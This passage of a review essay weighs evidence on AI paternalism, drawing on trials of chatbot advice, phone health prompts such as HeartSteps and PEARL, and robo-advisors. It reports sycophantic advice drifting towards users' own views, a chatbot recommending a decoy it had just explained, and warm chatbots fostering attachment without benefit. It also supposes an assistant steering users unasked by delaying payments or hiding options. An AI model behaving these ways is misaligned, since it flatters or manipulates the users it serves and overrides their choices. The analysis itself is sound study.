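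The twins were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they imitated, saw online targeting as less invasive of privacy, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. An assistant with the same tendencies might underestimate how much its user watches and overestimate how comfortable she is with being monitored. These biases would matter more than random errors because they would push many users' assistants in the same direction.

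Models can also be sensitive to framing. Earp and colleagues concede this in defending their proposed predictor, and quote a critic who notes that politeness and word choice can substantially change a model's performance. They reply that humans have the same weakness and that developers can reduce it, for example by asking a question in several ways and combining the answers. This reply is reasonable for a single prediction about dialysis, but the answers of an assistant meant to correct a user's framing errors shouldn't depend on whether she wrote "I spent $60 on dinner" or "I only spent $60 on dinner".

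### Guessing when the picture is poor

An assistant that is often wrong can still be safe if it detects when it is likely to be wrong. But a model that does this for factual questions, such as the capital of a province, may not do it for questions about its user. Developers can train a model on the agreed answers to factual questions, but there is often no agreed answer about what a user is aiming for.

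One participant in the study by Zhao and colleagues had recorded her screen only during spring break. The system still produced statements about her, and several described who she was that week but did not match how she normally saw herself.

Developers can test whether a person's data changes a prediction by asking a model for it with and without the data. If the two answers match, the data may have added nothing, and the prediction may be generic. The test can't show that a prediction is right. When Park and colleagues gave a model only demographics, its answers agreed with those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person's own answers only 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the model without data fell to 64%, and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

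People are not good at judging how well they know each other either. Talking about end-of-life wishes may not make surrogates much more accurate, but *I Wish I Knew* suggests that it makes them less likely to say they don't know. A study of African-American dialysis patients found that surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they and the patients agreed about the goals of care.

Knowing when a prediction is unreliable can matter more than being a little more accurate on average. Suppose a system predicts whether each worker saves too much or too little and is right 70% of the time, below the 75% needed to justify a full correction in the earlier savings example. Fully correcting everyone raises the average loss from 16 to 19.2. But suppose the 70% is an average of 90% accuracy for half the workers and 50% for the rest. If the system can identify the half it predicts well and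 fully corrects only those workers, the average loss falls to 11.2. If it can't, the best it can do is move everyone by 1.6 points instead of 4, for an average loss of 13.44.

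## Randomised trials of personal advice from AI assistants

An assistant might correctly predict that a user would, on reflection, prefer the car to the dinners, and advise her to save. The best evidence on whether such advice would make her better off comes from randomised trials, which randomly assign people to get such advice or something else and compare how they fare. Almost all of these trials test advice that people have agreed to receive, so they are only indirect evidence about paternalism.

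### The UK AI Security Institute trial

The most direct test comes from a UK government body that studies AI safety. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about that topic, and then discussed a problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported what they had done and how they felt.

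The researchers made eight versions of the chatbot, with or without each of three features: instructions to emphasise safety, instructions to give concrete advice, and access to personal information, including the person's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. A ninth group, about 256 people, talked to the same model about their hobbies or interests.

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two variations made no reliable difference. People did not become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice, so a bad recommendation could do a lot of harm.

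To measure well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and social life into one score. The table shows how changes in that score differed between groups, with 95% intervals in brackets. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so all the differences are small.

| Comparison | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
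| Personal advice vs hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice using personal information vs hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Advice with vs without personal information | – | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |

Talking about a problem left people feeling slightly worse than talking about a hobby, but the difference was no longer detectable after a few weeks. Personal information helped just enough to bring people level with the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think it probably offset the negative effect of dwelling on a problem rather than adding a benefit of its own.

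The higher rate of following advice can't explain much of that improvement. In the advice groups, people who followed the advice scored 0.11 higher at follow-up than people who didn't. Even if following the advice caused that whole difference, having 4.1 percentage points more people follow it would raise the average by less than 0.005, about a tenth of the 0.05 in the table. The personalised conversations may have been less upsetting, the advice may have been better, or the result may have been partly luck.

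The share of people who followed the chatbot's suggestions was 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups than in the hobby group. On the same assumption, that would raise the advice groups' average score by less than 0.02, which the trial was too small to detect. The trial does count against a large benefit, since the top of the interval is only 0.04 above the hobby group. It is also doubtful that following the advice caused the 0.11. In the hobby group, people who acted on the chatbot's suggestions scored 0.17 higher than those who didn't, so people who act on suggestions may be readier to make changes in their lives.

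The trial found little sign of harm. Around 6% to 8% of participants got markedly worse on short depression or anxiety scales, whichever conversation they had. But a separate model checked GPT-4o's replies and blocked any that looked harmful. It blocked very few, but 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one of them.

To train that checking model, the researchers asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to rate how harmful samples of advice were. Agreement between the experts was only slight to fair, depending on the subject. Such disagreement among trained people is a problem for the premise that someone else can identify the better option.

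The version of GPT-4o in the trial dated from May 2024, so it was more than two years old by late 2026. Newer models know more, but they don't necessarily give better advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The judges, who weren't told who had written each reply, ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The AI's lead over humans grew when the judges considered long-term benefit, but nobody in the study followed the advice.

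### Whether people really follow the advice

Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's reports of what they had done. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a decision with money at stake. Participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

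People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human adviser and its advice as more convincing. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The amount people intended to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards.

One reason may be that the AI adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser that moves this far towards the user's own view will correct few of her mistakes. She may also truthfully say she followed its advice when she only did what she had already planned.

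Choosing how much to give away is different from asking for help with a problem, and people may be more open to advice when they don't know what to do. Still, the result is a reason to treat the 75.6% as the share of people who felt they had followed the advice, rather than the share who acted differently because of it.

### When good information doesn't reach the user

Medical questions have right answers, so researchers can test AI advice without relying on people's moods or memories. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases,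 both no better than a control group.

The previous section suggested that an AI which knows what is wrong with a patient can usually just tell her. This result shows that telling her may not be enough, which a paternalist could take as a reason for the AI to act on its own judgement. But Bean and colleagues trace the problem to the interaction between people and models. If users leave out important symptoms, an assistant that acts for them will have the same incomplete information as one that advises them.

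### Does remembering the user help?

Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot a fixed set of facts before one conversation, whereas a real assistant may build up its information about a user over months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of giving a chatbot information about a user. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the person.

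To test reliance, the researchers asked participants to think of unusual uses for a household object while an AI offered suggestions. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. Participants whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and might not replicate.

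Results for disclosure were mixed. All three groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but the number of personal details in people's messages rose faster over the five days in the memory group. That group averaged 3.3 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.0 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, users may tell an assistant with a memory more about themselves without noticing.

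After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, including friends and experts. The questionnaire group did not show this drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person than one working from a questionnaire, which seems more like a machine, and is easier to substitute for a person. This explanation is a guess. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial also can't show how comfortable people would have felt after five days without one.

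After the first conversation, personalisation had also made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers wonder whether the chatbot seemed presumptuous for knowing so much so soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. It had been told to personalise its replies, though, which may have changed how it talked. The questionnaire group's willingness later rose faster and largely caught up.

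The trial did not measure whether anybody's relationships improved. In a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory made no difference to their emotional or social health.

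### Trials that found benefits

Other studies report that talking to AI makes people feel better. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, 2025) asked people how happy they were straight after discussing a topic with GPT-4 or writing about it in a journal. The chatbot users reported being happier on nine of twelve topics, and the difference was largest for painful ones such as guilt and depression. The chatbot was usually more positive than the person, who gradually took on its tone.

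The journal writers worked alone for about a minute on each topic, while each chat lasted around five minutes. The topics were random, but the paper doesn't describe random assignment to chatting or journaling. The two groups also differed in age and sex, although the main result held after the researchers adjusted for these differences. The study had no follow-up, so it can't show whether anyone was still happier the next day.

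Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, followed 486 US undergraduates for six weeks. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to Flourish, an app with an AI well-being coach, and put the rest on a waiting list. By the end, the app users reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience and some other measures, but not on depression, anxiety or stress.

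Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from getting attention or expecting to feel better, because the students on the waiting list got nothing in place of the app. But the app also encouraged students to do things that could plausibly have helped, such as complimenting a friend or going for a walk.

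### Why the results differ

| Study | Compared with | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | Writing a journal | Straight afterwards | Happier after the chatbot |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Over six weeks | Small gains on several scales, none on depression, anxiety or stress |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies | After two to three weeks | No difference |
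| Kirk and colleagues | Colder chatbot | After four weeks | No difference |

These results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose any friendly chat lifts people's mood for an hour, expecting help slightly improves their answers to questionnaires, and the advice itself does nothing. People would then feel better just after using a chatbot than just after writing in a journal, and app users would report doing better than people on a waiting list. But advice would help no more than a chat about hobbies, and it wouldn't make anyone happier a few weeks later.

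In the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model to make it warmer or colder towards users. People found the warm versions much more engaging at first, but about 60% of that advantage had gone by the twentieth conversation. The warm versions lifted people's mood a little more after each chat but didn't improve their well-being over the month. They also left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to have an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more. A provider that judged its assistant by early ratings would choose the warm version without seeing these effects.

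The result also depends on what people would otherwise have done with their time. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for two weeks while 319 others carried on using it. Those who gave it up became less lonely and spent more time with other people. An app that sends students out to see their friends may therefore help with loneliness, while an assistant that replaces those friends makes it worse.

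### From requested advice to unrequested correction

Participants in these trials agreed to talk to a chatbot and could ignore its advice. The trials therefore test AI as a tool that people choose to use. A paternalist could argue that the weak results support going further, because if people forget good advice or hear only what they want to hear, an assistant that acts on the advice for them might help them more. This argument assumes that the advice is good, which the trials don't establish.

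Well-being scales may also miss benefits of a good decision that take time to appear. Someone who leaves a bad job on a chatbot's advice may be anxious and short of money three weeks later, but a year later be glad they left. A trial would also show no average effect if the advice greatly helped half the participants and harmed the other half just as much. A welfarist could still favour intervening for those it helped, if the assistant could identify them.

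The closest thing to a test of unrequested correction is *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's "nudge unit". In the study, 3,793 adults in the UK and US made hypothetical choices designed to reveal common biases. Some had no AI, some could consult a chatbot, and some had to consult it before answering.

In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard that a better room was available for free. Without AI, people who had paid a large non-refundable fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a small one. Compulsory advice reduced this gap to 16 points. It also reduced people's tendency to abandon the more reliable route to an airport after one unlucky trip, from 32 points to 10.

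But compulsory advice also seems to have introduced a mistake. People chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one, and some also saw a "decoy", an option that cost as much as the expensive subscription but offered less. The decoy pushed people towards the expensive subscription when they had compulsory AI advice, but not when they had no AI. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could correctly explain that the decoy was there to sell the expensive subscription, and then recommend it as the logical choice anyway.

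A fourth group had to consult a chatbot that encouraged them to reflect instead of giving answers, much like the philosophy tutor that Koralus recommends. This chatbot did not significantly reduce the effect of the hotel fee. When the researchers took the chatbots away and set similar problems, none of the groups did measurably better or worse than people who had never had one.

More people also dropped out when advice was compulsory, probably because they disliked it or found it slow. Of those who started, 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of the group given compulsory advice and 65% of the group given the reflective chatbot. Dropout on this scale makes the results less reliable, because the people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. It also suggests that the cost of interference, *C* in the earlier notation, is not trivial even when people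 remain free to choose.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which researchers told people to talk to ChatGPT every day and assigned them personal topics, other topics or a free choice. The support was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted preferences even among those who hadn't. If that holds more widely, an assistant that offers unrequested help could make a user want more of it without doing her any good.

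### A trial that would test the argument

A direct test would use an assistant that sometimes steers people without being asked. Volunteers would let it see their bank accounts and book their restaurants. They would describe what they are saving for at the start and again on several later days, to check whether the answer changes. Whenever the assistant predicts that someone is about to make a mistake, a random draw would decide whether it does nothing, warns them, or steers them, perhaps by moving cheaper restaurants up the list or delaying a payment for a day.

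The most important comparison would be between telling people what the assistant recommends and steering them towards it. If telling them works just as well, there is no reason to steer them. Another group would get steering meant for a different participant, picked at random. If they did as well as people who got steering meant for them, the assistant's knowledge of the individual would add nothing, and a single rule for everybody would be enough. Human advisers with access to the same records could steer a further group, which would show whether AI paternalism is safer or riskier than human paternalism.

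After a year, the researchers would check people's savings and debts, whether they had got what they were saving for, and how satisfied they were with their lives. They would also show people a sample of their decisions and ask which they regretted. They could compare results for predictions made with more and less confidence to estimate how often the assistant was right at each level of confidence, and how much people lost when it was wrong.

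Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.05, like the one that personal information made in the UK trial, that is about 6,300 in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjust for how people were doing at the start. Randomising each decision would reduce the number needed to measure effects on spending. It wouldn't help with life satisfaction, because each person's year would include a mixture of all three treatments. For that, some people would have to get the same treatment throughout.

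Consent is a harder problem, because an ethics committee would want people to agree to take part, and steering someone who has agreed to it is not paternalism. The researchers could ask for general permission to change what the assistant shows or does, without saying when or how, and explain everything afterwards. Even so, people who strongly object to an assistant managing their choices would probably not sign up, so the trial would underestimate how much interference harms people.

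## Trials of phone prompts timed to a person's health behaviour

Health researchers run trials, mostly on walking, that randomize several times a day whether a phone prompts someone to act. The prompts come from just-in-time adaptive interventions, which are phone or wearable programs that use a person's current state to decide whether and how to prompt them. Participants have agreed to the prompts and can ignore them, so this is not paternalism. But some of the trials compare prompts based on personal data with random prompts and with no prompts, which trials of chatbot advice rarely do.

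### The parts of a program

*Missing data in microrandomized trials* divides such a program into six parts and illustrates them with MARS, a study of people giving up smoking. The table also shows the second version of HeartSteps, a walking app for people with mildly raised blood pressure, as Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Personalized HeartSteps*.

| Part | MARS | HeartSteps |
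|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Every two hours while the person is awake | Five times a day, chosen by the person |
| Data on the person's state | Stress, as the person reports it | Location, recent steps, temperature, use of the app, recent prompts |
| Options | An easy self-control strategy, a harder one, or nothing | A suggestion to be active, or nothing |
| Decision rule | If-then statements linking the data to an option | A rule that the program updates every night |
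| Near-term outcome | Use of a self-control strategy in the past hour | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
| Distant goal | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | More physical activity |

Designers choose a near-term outcome because they expect it to lead to the long-term goal. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* notes that programs often affect long-term outcomes through near-term ones. Whether a given program does so is an empirical question.

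Programs differ greatly in how often they decide whether to send a prompt. The review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* found 11 studies in which this happened every minute and another 11 in which it happened between once and several times a day. It also mentions one study in which the prompts included the reason they had appeared.

### Randomising every decision

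In 2015, Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomised trial because theories of behaviour were too general to specify when a program should prompt someone. This kind of trial randomises each person at every decision point, when the program could send a prompt, rather than once as in an ordinary trial. The first HeartSteps trial followed 37 sedentary adults for 42 days with five decision points a day, or 210 per person. At each one, the person had a 30% chance of receiving a suggestion to walk, a 30% chance of a suggestion to break up their sitting, and a 40% chance of no suggestion.

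The trial estimates the average difference in the next outcome between prompting and not prompting, at moments when the person is available:

effect = E[*Y* | *A* = 1, *I* = 1] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0, *I* = 1].

Here E means the average, *Y* is the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, *A* is 1 if the phone sends a suggestion, and *I* is 1 if the person is available. Someone who is driving or already walking is unavailable, and the phone sends them nothing. This formula works if the chance of a prompt stays the same. If that chance varies, analysts have to weight the moments to account for it.

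In the first HeartSteps trial, a suggestion to walk or to break up sitting added 35 steps to an average of 253 over the next 30 minutes, a result just short of statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, and suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At 35 steps per suggestion, someone who got three a day would have taken about 105 extra steps, or roughly a minute of walking. Even that assumes they didn't walk less later in the day, which a 30-minute step count can't detect.

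The effect also faded. At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps over the next half hour, more than doubling the number people took. The average gain over the six weeks was 59 steps, so most of the initial gain had gone well before the end.

Randomising each prompt is still much better than comparing people before and after. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a small trial with patients who had recently had weight-loss surgery. By the end, the patients were walking 1,866 more steps a day, but the randomised prompts had no significant effect on the number of steps patients took after receiving them. Recovery from surgery could explain much of the rise.

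### How HeartSteps learns when to prompt

The second version of HeartSteps no longer prompts with a fixed probability. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each option about as often as it thinks that option is the best one. For each person, it works roughly like this:

1. At a decision point, the program checks whether the person is available. If not, it sends nothing.
2. It estimates how much a suggestion would add to the reward in the person's current situation. The estimate is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so it includes how unsure the program is.
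3. It calculates the probability that this benefit is larger than *η*, an estimate of how much another prompt now would reduce later rewards.
4. It sends a suggestion with that probability, but never with a probability below 10% or above 80%, so that it keeps testing both options.
5. After 30 minutes it records the reward, which is the logarithm of the person's step count.
6. Every night it uses the day's rewards to update its estimates.

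The probability in step 3 is

Φ((*μ* − *η*)/*σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the program estimates that a suggestion adds 0.10 to the reward, or about 10% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If *η* is zero, the probability is 84%, which the limit reduces to 80%. If the person has had many prompts lately and *η* is 0.10, it is 50%. If the person then ignores the suggestions for two weeks, *μ* might drop to −0.05. With *η* at 0.05, the probability would be 16%.

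The program first uses the proxy measure in step 5, and every later decision depends on it. Because the measure is the logarithm of the step count, going from 50 steps to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. A walk on a sprained ankle counts as much as any other walk with the same number of steps. The program can learn when a suggestion makes this person walk, but its designers decided in advance that walking more is good for her.

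The program handles annoyance in a similar way. It keeps a running total called "dosage", which it multiplies by 0.95 at each decision point and raises by 1 if it has sent a prompt since the last one. A prompt's weight in the total halves after about 14 decision points, or just under three days. The program uses this total to estimate *η*, but *η* measures only lost steps, so someone who hates the prompts but obeys them looks like a complete success. In the notation of the welfarist case, the program counts the cost of interference, *C*, only when it leads to less walking later.

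A pilot with eight people revealed two faults in the program. One person didn't respond to suggestions, but the program still sent them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Another responded well at first but less from around 10 July, and the program didn't begin sending suggestions less often until 16 July. Liao and colleagues began revising the program, and proposed that it prompt less when there isn't enough evidence that prompts work.

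### Learning or luck

A program like this can seem to have learned something about a person when its results are due to chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues checked for this in *Did we personalize?* (2023), using data from 91 HeartSteps users. They re-ran the program 500 times on simulated versions of these users for whom suggestions had no benefit, and measured how often it seemed to find a benefit anyway.

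For 17 of the 63 users with enough data, the program had nearly always predicted that a suggestion would help. None of the 500 simulations produced as many such users. In similar tests, the program seemed to have learned that the benefit depended on where people were and on how much their walking at that time of day had varied over the past week. But the tests showed no sign that it had learned anything real from how much people used the app, which the designers had expected to matter.

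So HeartSteps probably did learn about individuals, although the simulations assume that its model of people's steps is correct. This doesn't show that its users walked more than they would have with randomly timed prompts, because every user got the learning version after the first two weeks. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long HeartSteps trial in which everyone gets the app, so the trial can measure the effect of single prompts but not the effect of using the app for a year.

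### PEARL

A much larger trial at Google included the missing comparisons. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group got no nudges, and the other three got one message a day from the same collection, at 6 am or 3 pm. In the first of these three, both the message and the time were random. In the second, a fixed rule matched messages to the barriers to exercise that people had reported in a survey. In the third, an algorithm learned from everyone's results which of six themes and two times to choose. It chose the option it estimated to be best 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their usual pattern.

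The table shows how many more daily steps the algorithm's group gained than each of the others, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) |
| Random nudges | 218 (64 to 372) | 147 (−15 to 309) |
| Nudges based on a survey | 238 (86 to 391) | 135 (−25 to 295) |

None of the trial's primary comparisons, which were for the second month, was statistically significant. The comparison with no nudges was significant but wasn't a primary comparison. In the abstract of the version a journal accepted in August, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules", which is clearly true only of the first month. The gains may have faded, or the first month's results may have been partly luck. A separate analysis of daily steps found only a slight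 downward trend in the algorithm's advantage, which could easily be due to chance.

More strikingly, the survey-based rule did no better than picking messages at random, even though behavioural scientists designed it and it used each person's own answers. Some of its messages relied on pavements or stairs that people didn't have nearby. Hayek thought planners would miss this kind of local fact. The algorithm had no information about pavements either, but it could learn from people's steps which messages worked. For a month, at least, learning from results worked better than expert theory, which supports the claim that AI can weaken the knowledge objection.

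It is less clear that the algorithm succeeded by treating people as individuals. It sent more messages about people's ability to exercise, and more messages in the afternoon, than the random group received. A single rule for everyone could do the same. The algorithm did use people's age, weight and recent steps, but PEARL had no group that got the best single rule, so it can't show how much the personal data added. The trial also didn't test timing very closely, since the algorithm could choose only between two times and could never decide to send nothing.

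The group without nudges went from about 5,600 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month, a bigger rise than the algorithm added. The trial began between February and June and recruited people who had been walking little, so better weather and a return to normal habits may explain the rise. Without a control group, researchers could have mistaken it for an effect of the nudges.

The analysis also covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. It excludes people who were already taking at least 8,000 steps a day and people without enough Fitbit data for both months. If some nudges led reluctant people to take off their Fitbits, those nudges would look more effective than they were.

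### Whether small gains add up

Yang and colleagues found 37 studies of just-in-time programs for physical activity, with 6,939 participants. Only four randomised trials reported enough step data to be combined. Their combined result was a gain of 534 steps a day, but the interval ran from −79 to 1,147 and results varied widely between trials. Yang and colleagues judged 15 of the 18 randomised trials to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

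The programs tended to look better when the comparison group got little or nothing. In a Dutch trial with 176 adults of low socioeconomic status, people with a just-in-time app took 202 fewer steps a day than people with a plain step counter, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, in a non-randomised study, 58 office workers broke up their sitting far more often with messages suited to the situation than with static ones (53% against 20%). Yang and colleagues conclude that the extra value of adaptive programs over simple apps remains unclear.

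Prompts can also work in the short term without changing much in the long term. Among heart patients in rehabilitation, text messages raised steps over the next hour by 10% or 17% in the early phase, depending on which watch the patients wore. But in a randomised trial with 220 heart patients, a just-in-time program made no significant difference to steps after three or six months, compared with a smartwatch and a basic app. In a 2026 micro-randomised trial with 287 adults who had high blood pressure, notifications had no overall effect even in the following hour, though the least active people took about 4% more steps.

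Lee and colleagues argue that an extra 200 to 300 steps a day, if kept up, could improve health, especially for people who are mostly sedentary. That is plausible, but PEARL lasted two months and didn't measure health.

Programs that aim at well-being directly have done little better. *Positive changes in daily life?* is a meta-analysis of programs that prompt people to do positive psychology exercises during the day. Across nine studies with 2,619 people, well-being improved by 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.27. Quality of life did not improve. Positive feelings rose by 0.29 standard deviations, on the edge of statistical significance, but the estimate had dropped to 0.08 at follow-up.

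### Messages written by language models

If prompts become less effective because people tire of the same phrases, a language model might help by writing a new message each time. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 28 days with 54 people, mostly students. Each day, participants answered questions about their mood and stress and wrote a few words about their situation. An app then picked one of five methods at random to produce a message encouraging exercise. Some methods used templates written by psychologists, and others used a language model. In some, a learning algorithm similar to the one in HeartSteps chose the technique, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the participant with other people.

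Participants rated the language model's messages as much more helpful than the templates. The best-rated method, which gave the model the person's earlier messages and ratings, averaged 3.89 out of 5. Adding the learning algorithm made no difference. The algorithm may have had too little data, since each method could have produced at most about 300 messages in the whole study. When the language model chose the technique itself, it relied heavily on a single one.

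People seemed to value a reply that took account of what they had just written, which a template can't do. Such a reply may be more pleasant without making anyone exercise more, and Hofer and colleagues used the helpfulness rating as both the main outcome and the algorithm's reward. Such ratings can be only loosely related to what happened. In PEARL's exit survey, 11% of the people in the control group who replied rated the customisation of the nudges favourably, although they hadn't received any.

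Yang and colleagues also describe a study in which GPT-4 designed prompts for three invented heart patients. Its designs got better ratings than designs by health professionals, but no real patients took part.

### Prompts that people ignore

Most prompts get no response. In *NudgeRank* (2024), a system for a large physical activity program sent 1.12 million nudges in 12 weeks, and people opened 13% of them, about three times the usual rate. They marked 2% of the opened nudges as not useful and 12% as useful, which is about 1.5% of all the nudges sent. People who got nudges still walked more than those who didn't, by about 180 steps a day in one group and 70 in another.

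People who opened more nudges also walked more, but this doesn't show that opening them helped, since people who already like walking may be more interested in reading about it. Ten of the 37 participants in the first HeartSteps trial never interacted with the app, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalysed the data.

A program that learns from step counts can keep adjusting its prompts for someone who never reads them, because the tracker still supplies data. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) includes records from one participant who wore a Fitbit 88% of the time but looked at the app on only 3% of the occasions recorded.

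None of this measures the burden of the prompts on people who do read them. A trial could ask participants at random moments what they would pay to skip the next prompt, much as Allcott and Kessler did with home energy letters. Withdrawals are a cruder measure. In PEARL, they were highest in the group that got no nudges, at 13.5%, perhaps because those people had signed up for messages that never came. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, 93 people enrolled, 54 completed at least one day, and 28 filled in the final questionnaire, even though anyone who left in the first two weeks was not paid.

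The participants in these trials had all volunteered, and people who never asked for prompts would probably respond less and mind them more. An assistant could make up for the weaker response by steering people in ways that are harder to ignore, such as delaying a payment or leaving a restaurant off a list. But a wrongly delayed payment could cost someone a late fee, which is worse than having to glance at a badly timed suggestion to walk.

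## Automated financial advice: account data, simulations and enforcement cases

Robo-advisors are automated services that use a questionnaire and account data to choose and manage a client's investments. Most of what they do isn't paternalism, because clients sign up for it, but they already move clients' money without asking about each transaction, rather than only prompting clients to act. Researchers can use the services' detailed records to work out what clients gained or lost.

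### How a robo-advisor works

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service was the largest robo-advisor in the world in early 2019, managing $115 billion. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, describe how it works:

1. A new client gives her financial goals, her time horizon, her tolerance for risk and some facts about herself.
2. An algorithm uses her risk tolerance and time horizon to place her on one of five "glide paths", which set how the risk in her portfolio changes over time.
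3. The service forecasts her cash flow, estimates her chance of reaching her goals, and proposes a portfolio. This consists mainly of index funds, which hold a whole market cheaply instead of picking winners.
4. A human adviser explains the plan, and she accepts or declines it.
5. The service then makes the trades automatically. It checks her portfolio every quarter and trades again if the mix has moved far from its target.

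Vanguard now rebalances a portfolio when its mix is off target by 5% or more. Suppose a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by 30% and the bonds don't change, she has $11,800, 66% of it in shares. To get back to 60%, the service would sell $720 of shares and buy bonds.

The limited menu and the automatic trades steer the client. She can't use the service to bet on a single company, and rebalancing sells whatever has just done well, which she might refuse if asked at the time. These features would be paternalistic if a firm imposed them for her own good. But she has seen the plan and agreed to it, much like a patient who signs a Ulysses contract, and she can leave the service.

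Defaults are harder to classify, because clients may not notice that they have a choice. By default, one Indian brokerage's tool optimizes the balance of return and risk. Clients can set a different target, but they do so less than 5% of the time.

The usual measure of that balance is the Sharpe ratio:

(expected return − return on a safe asset) / volatility.

If a portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 16%, and a safe asset pays 2%, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio is 0.25. Diversification can raise this ratio. If two stocks have the same expected return, a volatility of 30% each and a correlation of 0.2, putting half the money in each reduces volatility to about 23% without reducing the expected return.

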